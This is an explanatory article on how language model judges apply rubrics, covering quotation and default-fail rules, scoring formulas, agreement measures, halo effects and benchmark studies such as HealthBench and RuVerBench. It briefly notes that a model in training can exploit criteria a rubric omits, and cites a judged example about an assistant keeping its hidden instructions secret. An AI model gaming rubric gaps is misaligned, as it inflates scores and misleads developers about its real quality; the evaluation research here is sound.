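# Rubrics, Required Quotations and Default-Fail Rules for Language Model Judges

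## What does a language model judge do with a rubric?

A rubric is a written list of requirements for a piece of work, with rules for scoring them. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and developers of language models now use them to grade what the models write. Because the models write far more than people can read, developers often have another language model do the grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric in this setting as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs.

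The judge is the model that grades, which some sources call a grader, autorater or verifier. The submission is the text it grades, which may be an answer, a report or the log of everything an AI agent did during a task. A criterion is one requirement in the rubric. A verdict is the judge's decision on one criterion, and a rationale is the explanation it writes with the verdict.

Many schemes add two rules about evidence. A quotation requirement makes the judge copy out the passage that supports its verdict. A default-fail rule counts a criterion as failed unless the judge shows the required evidence. Supporters often claim both that these rules make verdicts more accurate and that they make verdicts easier to check.

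### From essay marking to model training

Rubrics were a response to unreliable human grading. Critics were calling essay tests unreliable as early as 1912, according to *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment*, and in 1941 the College Board, which runs university entrance tests in the United States, stopped using them. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many judges grade the same set of student papers. More than half of the variability in the grades came from random error or the judges' individual preferences.

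Suskie (2015) recounts in *An assessment beach read* that those readers had sorted thousands of papers into piles with no guidance. Diederich's team used the readers' comments to extract five factors behind the sorting: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. By 1974 Diederich had turned these factors into a "rating slip" with eight criteria, each scored on a five-point scale, with double weight on ideas and organisation. Educators now call such an instrument an analytic rubric because each criterion gets its own score, whereas a holistic rubric gives one score for the whole piece.

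The first widely used language model judges, in 2023, worked holistically. A developer showed the judge an answer and asked for a mark, or showed it two and asked which was better. Zheng and colleagues found that year that strong judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time on open-ended chat. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result alongside later evidence of bias towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position. A developer also can't tell from a single mark which requirement the answer missed.

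Designers responded by splitting the judgment into smaller parts. Some asked for a separate score on each quality, as Diederich had. Others reduced each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, which Chen and colleagues call an atomic rubric. Their largest example from a professional field is HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations.

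Rubric judges produce the scores that people use to compare models in benchmarks. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional reasoning, gives each task 15 criteria, and its judge sees one criterion at a time and returns pass or fail. Rubric scores also serve as rewards in training, where a model learns to raise them. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model this way on prompts with about seven criteria each, and the judging for 50 training steps cost roughly $12. Their open-source grading software is also called *Autorubric*.

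The third job is reviewing agent transcripts, the step-by-step logs of an agent's actions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a judge that read agents' code, outputs and data pipelines and flagged misuse of test data 23 times. The judges in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) read transcripts of safety audits and score each of eight dimensions from 1 to 10, with a short string of evidence for each.

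Prompts for both training and transcript review contain rules about evidence. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a paper on training rewards, reserves scores near 100 for submissions with affirmative evidence of near-ideal work. LangChain's *GRADER_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, the standing instruction for a judge in the company's agent software, contains a default-fail rule: "every criterion you cannot positively confirm should be marked failed". The judge must then state what evidence would have been needed. *Grader Agent*, an instruction file for a similar judge, requires proof for a pass and gives the evidence its own field in the record.

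### One grading call

Suppose a language model has had the task of summarising a drug trial for patients, and has written this:

> The drug cut hospital stays from 9 to 7 days. The trial had 120 patients. Both doctors and patients knew who got the drug.

The rubric has four criteria:

1. gives the main result with its number
2. says the trial was not blinded
3. recommends a change of dose (negative)
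4. is clear to a lay reader

A trial is blinded when patients, doctors or both do not know who is getting the drug. Criterion (3) is negative, meaning it describes a fault that lowers the score if found. A careful human reader would say the summary satisfies (1), (2) and (4) and does not have the fault in (3).

Rao and Callison-Burch's software calls the judge separately for each criterion. The call for criterion (2) contains the task, the submission, the criterion labeled as positive or negative, and standing instructions. Under these instructions, the judge must decide only whether the thing described is present, without letting its opinion of the whole submission affect that decision. It must also be strict about facts and flexible about wording.

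The judge returns a short structured record. One field holds the verdict, which is met, unmet, or an abstention if the judge cannot assess the criterion. Another holds a rationale of one or two sentences, which must cite specific text from the submission. For criterion (2), a good reply would give the verdict "met", quote "Both doctors and patients knew who got the drug", and explain that a trial in which everyone knows the treatment is not blinded.

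Some schemes require the quotation in a set format. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) number the sentences of the submission and require the judge to return a sentence number and words copied exactly from that sentence. A program can then run a quotation check by looking up those words.

Schemes differ in how they present the criteria and what reply they require. *RuACT* (2026) sends the judge all the criteria in one numbered list and gets back only "present" or "not present" for each. The judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) writes its critique before its verdict. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the reply must begin with "yes" or "no", followed by the justification. The order affects how much we can learn from a rationale, because a language model writes from left to right. A justification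 written after the "yes" cannot have shaped it, though the model may have reasoned privately before writing either.

The judge's other inputs also affect what it can confirm. The judge in *RuACT* sees the user's request and the final answer, but no reference answer. Such a judge can confirm that the patient summary reports a result with a number, but not that hospital stays fell from 9 days to 7.

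An ordinary program, with no language model involved, turns the verdicts into a score. Rao and Callison-Burch give each criterion a weight $w_i$, negative for a negative criterion, and set $v_i$ to 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 if it is "unmet". For a rubric with at least one positive criterion,

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{W_+}\right)$$

where $W_+$ is the sum of the positive weights and "clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. Let criteria (1), (2) and (4) each weigh 1 and criterion (3) weigh −1. The correct verdicts on the patient summary then give 3/3, a score of 1. Had the summary also told patients to double their dose, criterion (3) would have subtracted a point and left 2/3, about 0.67.

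### The patient summary, graded four ways

A judge asked for one overall mark might give the summary 7 out of 10. The developer can't tell whether that mark reflects a missed sentence about blinding, a bias against short answers, or nothing in particular.

Grading by criterion gives four verdicts: met, met, not met, met. If the judge wrongly decides that the summary never says the trial was unblinded, the score drops from 1 to 0.67. The record shows which criterion lost the point, but a bare "not met" doesn't include the judge's reason.

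The four criteria differ once the judge has to quote evidence for each. Criterion (1) is easy because the first sentence is clear evidence for it. The judge can also quote a sentence for criterion (2), but that sentence doesn't use the word "blinded", so a reviewer has to know what blinding is to see that it fits. Several schemes explicitly allow judges to accept such a match. For example, *KWBench* passes an answer that discusses misaligned incentives without using the phrase "principal-agent problem".

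The judge has nothing to quote for criterion (3), because the summary does not mention dosage and no single sentence can prove that. The judge can only establish it by reading the whole summary. *RuACT*'s instructions to the judge include a simple example of the same situation, in which the response "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries".

Criterion (4) depends on the whole text in another way. Quoting one clear sentence doesn't show that the summary is clear, because a summary with two clear sentences and one impenetrable one could supply the same kind of quotation. Hong and colleagues allow for this by matching the type of evidence to the criterion. The judge quotes a sentence for a specific claim or a grammar error, and a paragraph for organisation. For tone or overall flow, it writes a short statement about the document and quotes some representative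 passages. If it can't do even that, it keeps its decision but lowers its confidence or flags the case for a person.

Adding a strict default-fail rule means that every criterion needs a passage that proves it. Criterion (1) passes. Criterion (2) passes if the judge accepts the paraphrase and fails if the judge requires the word "blinded". Criterion (4) fails because no passage proves that a whole text is clear. The score for the same summary therefore falls to 0.67, or to 0.33 if (2) also fails.

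Criterion (3) fails for lack of evidence whether it is worded as a fault, "recommends a change of dose", or as a virtue, "does not recommend a change of dose". With the first wording, the summary correctly receives no penalty, but with the second it loses a point for a fault it does not have. Both wordings occur in practice. The strawberry criterion in *RuACT* counts an absence as "present", while in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* an example given to the judge shows that a concise response does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose".

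### Counting a judge's mistakes

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts, usually from people. A false pass is a pass on a criterion that the submission does not satisfy, and a false fail is a fail on one that it does. In pilot runs for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the judge made crude false passes, giving positive scores to empty outputs and to runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance. *OmniStepBench* now sends suspicious scores to a second judge from a different model family and sets the task score to zero if that judge finds the score unsupported.

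A false pass on a negative criterion lowers the submission's score, because the judge has marked a fault as present when it is absent. For example, a judge might mark "recommends a change of dose" as met when the summary recommends nothing.

A judge can score high on accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, without checking submissions carefully. Suppose that in 100 verdicts, the submission meets the criterion 80 times and misses it 20 times. Judge A passes everything. Judge B passes 72 of the 80 that meet the criterion and 6 of the 20 that miss it.

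| Measure | Meaning | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | unsatisfied criteria that the judge passes | 20 | 6 |
| False fails | satisfied criteria that the judge fails | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 80% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the accuracy on satisfied criteria and the accuracy on unsatisfied ones | 50% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance: 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect | 0 | 0.58 |

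The two judges have similar plain accuracy but different balanced accuracy, which gives the 20 unsatisfied criteria the same total weight as the 80 satisfied ones. Kappa also separates the judges, by correcting for chance agreement. Judge B passes 78% of the criteria and the reference verdicts pass 80%, so two raters deciding independently at those rates would agree on 66.8% of cases by chance. Judge B actually agrees with the reference on 86%, which is 19.2 of the 33.2 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, for a kappa of 0.58.

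Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement beyond chance on ordered scores, such as essay marks from 1 to 6, where a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. The penalty for each disagreement is the square of its size divided by the square of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 6, a judge that is one mark out gets a penalty of 1/25, and one that is three marks out gets 9/25. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total expected by chance.

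The same judge can look much better on one of these measures than on another. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, its verdicts matched the reference labels 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. On four graded qualities, it matched the exact label only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time, and its QWK on one of the four, naturalness, reached 0.72. A language model generated the reference labels, and half of them received a second annotation pass, so the figures measure agreement with human readers only indirectly.

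Human reference verdicts have a weakness too, because readers disagree with each other, as Diederich's team found in 1961. If two careful readers disagree about whether the patient summary is clear, the judge has no fixed answer to match, and some of its apparent errors reflect disagreement among people.

### Accuracy and checkability

A verdict is accurate if a competent reader would reach the same one. It is checkable if someone with the grading record can tell whether it is accurate without regrading the whole submission.

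Hong and colleagues treat agreement with human scores and auditability as separate quantities in their formal scheme. They look for the grading procedure that agrees most with human scores, subject to two constraints. Scores may shift only by a limited amount when somebody rewords or reorders the rubric, and auditability must meet a minimum. They define auditability as the fraction of the judge's evidence items that satisfy their verification rules, for instance that the quoted words occur in the cited sentence. A judge could reach 100% auditability and still be wrong about every criterion.

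The patient summary shows that a verdict's accuracy is separate from how easily a reviewer can check it. Suppose a judge marks criterion (2) as passed and quotes "The trial had 120 patients." The verdict is right and the quotation is in the submission, but it has nothing to do with blinding, so a reviewer will wonder whether the judge was right by luck. Another judge marks criterion (2) as failed, quotes the sentence about doctors and patients, and explains that the word "blinded" does not appear. That verdict is wrong, but a reviewer can correct it in a few seconds. A third judge gets all four criteria right but records only its verdicts. It is the most accurate of the three, but a reviewer can discover this only by grading the summary again.

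## How should criteria be written, scored and combined?

If a criterion has no right answer, a judge can't score it accurately. Reviewers also can't check a verdict if they read the criterion differently from the judge. Both problems arise when the criterion is written.

### What makes a criterion gradable

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) includes the rules given to the experts who wrote rubrics for its benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Several apply well beyond that benchmark, and the patient summary shows why.

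To be gradable, a criterion should contain only one condition. If a criterion is "gives the main result and the number of patients", a summary that gives only the result half satisfies it, and two careful judges could return opposite verdicts. GIM requires its writers to split such a criterion in two.

A criterion should contain the answer, so that the judge only has to compare the response with it. "States that hospital stays fell from 9 days to 7" does this, whereas "gives the correct change in hospital stays" makes the judge work out the change, perhaps without the trial report. Whatever a criterion refers to must also stay the same over time, so GIM's writers may refer to the 47th US president but not to the current one.

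A criterion must describe something the judge can observe in the material it receives. A judge that sees only a three-sentence summary can't tell whether "the writer read the whole trial report" is true, but a judge with the full transcript of the agent's work might be able to. The same criterion can therefore be gradable in one scheme and not in another.

Finally, criteria should be independent, so that one mistake doesn't lower a submission's score twice. Patel and colleagues give the example of a murder puzzle with the criteria "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob". An answer that names the right killer but the wrong victim fails both. Changing the second criterion to "Larry was the killer" removes the overlap.

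Some kinds of criteria are hard to judge however carefully they are worded. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply 931 expert-written criteria to reports from three AI research systems. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of verdicts about listing items or going into depth.

Developers can look for badly worded criteria before using a rubric. Patel and colleagues tested their rubric with several judge models and rewrote the criteria on which the judges' stated confidence was consistently low. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, includes three reliability tests, which check whether different judge models agree, whether one judge repeats its own decisions, and whether scores remain stable when the rubric is paraphrased. These tests avoid the expense of human labels, but without those labels a rubric can pass all three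 even if every judge misreads it in the same way.

### Rewriting "is clear to a lay reader"

Criterion (4) of the patient-summary rubric is the vague one. A writer could replace it with four criteria that a judge can settle by looking:

- states the main result in the first two sentences
- has no sentence longer than 25 words
- uses none of the terms "blinded", "randomised", "placebo" or "adverse event" without explaining it
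- says what each number counts

The patient summary satisfies all four. So does this one:

> Stays fell from 9 to 7 days. Both knew. The trial had 120 patients. The drug did that.

A patient reading it could not tell who knew what, yet a clear summary with one 28-word sentence fails. Judges should agree more often when they use the rewritten criteria, but they will be agreeing about something slightly different from clarity. GIM's guidance makes the same trade when it requires writers to replace a criterion about clear, readable formatting with "Uses a bullet-point list", since plenty of bulleted answers are hard to read.

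Judges who score each criterion separately can also miss what the text as a whole lacks. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which judges who used a detailed rubric to give one overall verdict did better than judges who worked criterion by criterion, on tasks where completeness mattered. A writer who cares about clarity itself may want to keep one criterion for the whole text alongside the narrow ones, though judges will be less consistent on it.

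### Yes or no, levels, and partial credit

Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* software supports three types of criterion. A binary criterion gets MET or UNMET. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. A nominal criterion has unordered categories, and the rubric's writer gives each category a value between 0 and 1.

The judge can also return CANNOT_ASSESS, and the developer chooses in advance how that affects the score. The SKIP setting drops the criterion from the calculation, while ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL keep it at a set value. If the judge abstains on criterion (4) of the patient summary and gets the rest right, SKIP gives a perfect 2/2 and ZERO gives 2/3.

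Binary verdicts had higher accuracy than graded ones in the chatbot test described earlier, partly because a guess between two labels is more likely to be right than a guess among several. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against ranking the types on this evidence, since their data has only one binary criterion. Overall accuracy can also be high when a judge misses most cases of one label. On the only nominal criterion, response length, the judge was right 81% of the time but recognised only 14% of the responses labelled too long.

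Language model judges tend to cluster their scores on a few points of an ordered scale. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend short scales in which each level describes something observable. Chen and colleagues report that one group broke its scales into yes-or-no questions, which significantly improved agreement between raters. But yes-or-no questions don't record degree, so a question about unexplained jargon can't distinguish a summary with one such term from a summary with ten.

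Patel and colleagues keep degree by having the judge give each criterion a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, together with a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The score for a response with $n$ criteria is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i c_i$$

The sum is divided by $n$, not by the total confidence, so doubt always lowers the score. A criterion that the judge rates fully satisfied with confidence 0.6 adds as much as one it rates 60% satisfied with full confidence, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a low score comes from a flawed answer or an uncertain judge.

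### Physicians' criteria with plus and minus points

HealthBench, the medical benchmark introduced earlier, has criteria written for each conversation, with points attached. Its physicians came from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduce one full rubric. The user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has nine positive criteria worth 75 points in total and five negative ones worth −10 each. Shortened, some of them are:

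| Points | Criterion |
|---|---|
| +10 | advises working with staff to arrange immediate transport to an emergency facility |
| +9 | stresses that time is critical |
| +7 | says that fluids, walking and light pressure may help a prolonged labour |
| −10 | fails to advise calling for help and preparing for transfer |
| −10 | advises measures such as light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions |
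| −10 | advises pulling strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck |

Experts wrote these criteria, but they still break GIM's rules. A response that never mentions transfer misses the +10 and also receives the −10, so one omission lowers the score by 20 points. The physicians may have wanted that emphasis, but a single criterion with a larger weight would have made it explicit. The two criteria about pressure are worse, because a judge could reasonably award 7 points and deduct 10 for the same sentence of advice.

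Criteria this specific are expensive, and the alternative is a general list used for every question. Dhole and Agichtein compared the two using material from HealthBench. Several judges from the Qwen model family had to pick a physician's response over a bad one, using either no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared between groups of similar questions, or the criteria for that particular question. The question-specific criteria consistently worked best. With the coarser ones, judges often marked both responses as meeting every criterion, which produced ties. The test was fairly easy, though, because a model had written the bad responses by following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Many of them were therefore probably off topic, which question-specific criteria are well suited to catching.

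### Adding up the verdicts

When all the weights $w_i$ are positive, the usual score is a weighted mean of the verdicts $v_i$ (1 for met, 0 for unmet):

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Rubrics with negative criteria need the *Autorubric* formula given earlier, which divides by the positive points alone. A rubric with only negative criteria has no positive points to divide by, so *Autorubric* instead starts at 1 and subtracts the share of the total penalty weight that the response triggered.

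An all-must-pass rule ignores weights. If $P$ is the set of requirements and $N$ the set of faults,

$$\text{pass} = \prod_{i \in P} v_i \prod_{j \in N} (1 - v_j)$$

which equals 1 only if the judge finds every requirement met and no fault present.

The pass mark for two imaginary responses to the woman in labour is 0.75. Response A meets all nine positive criteria but also tells her helpers to pull strongly on the baby's head. Response B commits no fault but omits the advice on fluids and walking (7 points) and the sentence about time being critical (9 points).

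| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, with each fault reworded as "does not ..." | 115/125 = 0.92, pass | 109/125 = 0.87, pass |
| Negative weights | 65/75 = 0.87, pass | 59/75 = 0.79, pass |
| All must pass | 0, fail | 0, fail |
| Negative weights, but any fault sets the score to 0 | 0, fail | 0.79, pass |

Every row uses the same verdicts. Both sums pass the response with the dangerous advice and score it above the safer one. The all-must-pass rule fails both responses, the safer one because of two small omissions. The last rule gives the result most people would want here, and it requires someone to decide beforehand which faults no amount of good advice can offset.

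All-must-pass scoring is right for some tasks. One GIM problem is to list the five turns that lead through a maze. It has one criterion for each turn and a sixth for using a numbered list. A numbered list with one wrong turn meets five of the six criteria, but its route doesn't reach the exit.

The strict rule also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 14 criteria, and its errors are independent. A flawless response passes all 14 with probability $0.95^{14}$, or about 49%. Under the negative-weight formula, the same judge gives the flawless response an average score of about 0.92.

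Negative criteria can also be written with the wrong sign. Dhole and Agichtein print a rubric that a model generated for the labour question without examples. It has 17 positive points and 17 negative ones, and every negative criterion describes good behaviour, such as avoiding a definitive diagnosis. A response that did everything right would therefore score 0, while one with all the listed virtues and all the intended faults would score 1. Across 300 HealthBench questions, physicians' responses averaged −0.035 under rubrics generated this way and 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Inverted criteria may explain part of that gap.

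Judges make the same mistake when the rubric is sound. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response made up entirely of questions and a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. The judge explained correctly that the response failed, then recorded the criterion as met. A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, recorded the same wrong verdict. A reviewer could catch the first error by reading Haiku's one-paragraph explanation, but GPT-6 Luna gave only a number. It is safer to write a criterion that describes the fault, give it negative points, and let the program do the subtraction.

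### Do better-worded rubrics bring judges closer to people?

Advice on how to word criteria is more common than experiments that test it. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several rubric edits on student essays and on responses to written instructions. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's scores agreed with existing human scores. Kendall's τ compares how two raters order pairs of texts. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and around 0 if their orderings are unrelated.

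| Task and judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, plus examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in essays, Llama 3.1 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama 3.1 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Adding examples and context helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion. The gain was tiny on some criteria, while the word-choice row shows one of the largest. The same additions sometimes made Llama perform worse. Asking each question in a separate call made the biggest difference on instruction-following, where a judge that answered all the questions together tended strongly to answer "yes".

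Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics and strict ways of combining scores tend to lower agreement, but the evidence for this is weaker. They infer the effect of complexity from differences between three essay assignments, which also differ in other ways. Their strict rule for essays ranked one above another only if it was at least as good on every sub-score and better on at least one, so one wrong sub-score could undo a ranking. They used a different rule for instruction-following, so they did not compare the two rules on the same data. Both judges are also old models now.

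A more recent study also found a modest benefit from examples. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded student answers before it marked college chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong.

Han and Kim asked whether a developer could repair a rubric without paying for human labels. They treated disagreement between judges as a sign that a clause was unclear. Five judges from three companies scored a sample of texts, and Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most. It received the disputed texts and the judges' reasons but no human scores. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

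On a set of news summaries, the repair made the judges agree more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters beyond chance, rose by 0.069, and the control edits produced almost none of that gain. The judges' agreement with expert readers did not change detectably (τ changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and on a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the edited criteria covered only 15% of the cases.

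The patient summary example shows why. Suppose some judges take "is clear to a lay reader" to mean "has no jargon" and others take it to mean "tells patients what the result means for them". The editor picks the first reading and the judges adopt it. If the human readers had the second in mind, the judges now agree with one another about the wrong thing. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. Editing the disputed clauses may also have been slightly worse for agreement with humans than editing the others, though their figures don't establish this. Three of their five judges came from the same model family as the editor, which may have made its readings unusually easy for the panel to adopt.

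### Criteria that nobody wrote

If the patient-summary rubric had no criterion about blinding, a summary that hid the trial's main weakness could score 1, even with every verdict accurate and every quotation genuine. Rules about evidence can't reveal the missing criterion, because the judge only looks for evidence on the criteria it has. A model in training can learn to exploit what the rubric leaves out.

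Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured how much generated rubrics leave out. They used four test tasks from due diligence, in which lawyers and analysts check documents before a company deal. Senior practitioners had written a reference rubric of 58 to 73 criteria for each task. A language model wrote its own criteria from the same instructions and documents, without seeing the reference.

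The model did well when there was no limit on how many criteria it could write, covering 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. It searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contracts clause by clause or following one name through all the files, and produced 336 to 478 criteria per task. In tests of the method, each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more criteria with the existing ways added at most 1.5.

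Grading with 400 criteria is impractical, so the system had to select a subset, and it selected poorly. Its 60 highest-ranked criteria covered only 34.9% of the experts' list. The pool contained better ones, since 60 criteria chosen with the experts' list in view reached the full 87.6%. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, so a check that appeared only once, such as reconciling seven retention awards in a memo with six in the schedule, would tend to rank low.

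The exact percentages may be unreliable, because there were only four tasks and the same model generated the criteria and decided which ones matched, with no human check. But the gap was large on all four tasks, which suggests a sensible division of labour in which a model proposes a wide range of criteria and a person who knows the field picks from them.

A model-written rubric can leave a judge less accurate than having no rubric at all. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o judged 55.6% of cases correctly without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had generated naively. In another test, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average over 1,147 hard comparisons. The model-written rubrics concentrated on surface features such as format and length, and neglected the task's implicit requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible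 or safe.

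## Should each criterion be judged separately?

A developer with a finished rubric can send the judge every criterion in one call or make a separate call for each. *Autorubric* makes four calls to grade the patient summary, while *RuACT* makes one. Separate calls cost more, but their supporters expect more accurate verdicts. Huynh and colleagues found a large gain on instruction-following, but they used judges that are now old. Results with newer judges are more mixed.

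### The halo effect

The main argument for separate calls comes from research on human raters. A teacher who likes an essay's ideas may also mark its spelling generously, which psychologists call the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike (1920) and quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". Similarly, a model judge that rates the patient summary highly for its crisp first sentence might pass the criterion about blinding without checking for a sentence that satisfies it.

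Language model judges seem prone to something similar. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that they often conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. Grading everything in one call may make this worse, because a judge that has just written "met" for three criteria has those verdicts in its input when it grades the fourth.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a formal version of what an ideal judge would do:

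$$\mathcal{M}(c,R)[r] = \mathcal{M}(c,R')[r]$$

Here $c$ is the submission, $R$ and $R'$ are any two lists of criteria that both contain criterion $r$, and each side of the equation is judge $\mathcal{M}$'s verdict on $r$ when it receives one of the lists. The verdict on blinding, for example, should be the same whether or not the list also has a criterion about dosage. The paper calls it interference when the two verdicts differ.

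Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents interference between criteria, but it doesn't rule out halo, because the judge still reads the whole submission. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* gives an example, simplified from a real case. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refuses, citing a hidden rule. The judge's only criterion is that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passes the assistant because it correctly refused to reveal secrets, even though citing the rule violated the criterion.

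### Do judges show more halo than people?

An essay may get high marks on every criterion because of a halo effect, or because good writers often have both good ideas and good grammar. To detect a halo effect, a researcher has to remove the effect of real quality first, then check whether the remaining errors are correlated across criteria.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 judges and 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Each judge scored each essay on five competencies in a single call. A statistical model then predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's departures from those predictions on different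 competencies. A value of 0 means that excess generosity on one competency does not predict excess generosity on the others.

The judges averaged 0.264. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays and got a pooled value of 0.148. The gap of 0.116 just exceeded the threshold of 0.10 set in advance, which suggested that judges show more halo than people.

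But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different scales. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed judges and humans together. The direction reversed:

| Essays | Judges' residual halo | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

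No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was made after the first result was known, in response to a reviewer's objection. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the judges. One possible reason is that the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and 11 judges outnumber two people. If a human rater likes an essay more than the judges do, that rater's scores on every trait will be above the estimate, which looks like halo.

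In a smaller, exploratory test, six cheaper judges scored each ENEM competency in its own call. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six. Some of that drop may be noise, because a judge's replies vary from call to call at the study's standard setting. Separate calls add this variation to each score independently, which weakens any correlation between the scores. Less halo also does not mean that any single score is more accurate.

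### The effect on accuracy

The strongest evidence for separate calls comes from long submissions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases, each with a submission, one criterion and a human verdict. The submissions are research reports in 1,615 cases, averaging about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and coding agents' transcripts in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

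The benchmark's main test gave 18 judges one criterion per call. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on reports (94.7%), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on transcripts (89.4%). The two human groups averaged 94.49% on reports and 90.50% on transcripts when scored against the final labels. This comparison favours the humans, because their answer became the final label wherever the two groups agreed. The best judges were therefore at least close to trained annotators on these tasks.

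The researchers then took a fifth of the cases and had six judges grade several criteria per call. Accuracy on reports changed little, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. On transcripts, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. The sample was small, with only about 29 unsatisfied transcript criteria if it kept the full set's proportions, so one extra false pass would lower a judge's score by nearly 2 points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such large losses in all six judges. The evidence in a transcript is scattered among commands, edits and failed attempts, and a judge with five criteria has to search for five things at once.

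Results differ for short submissions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion from nine test sets, which include chemistry answers, HealthBench replies, chatbot dialogues and essays by English learners. Three inexpensive judges first graded one criterion per call, which took 5,003 calls. Eight days later they graded everything again with the whole rubric in each call, which took 1,021 calls, and still gave one verdict per criterion.

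| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by judging the whole rubric at once, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed when a whole-rubric call was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
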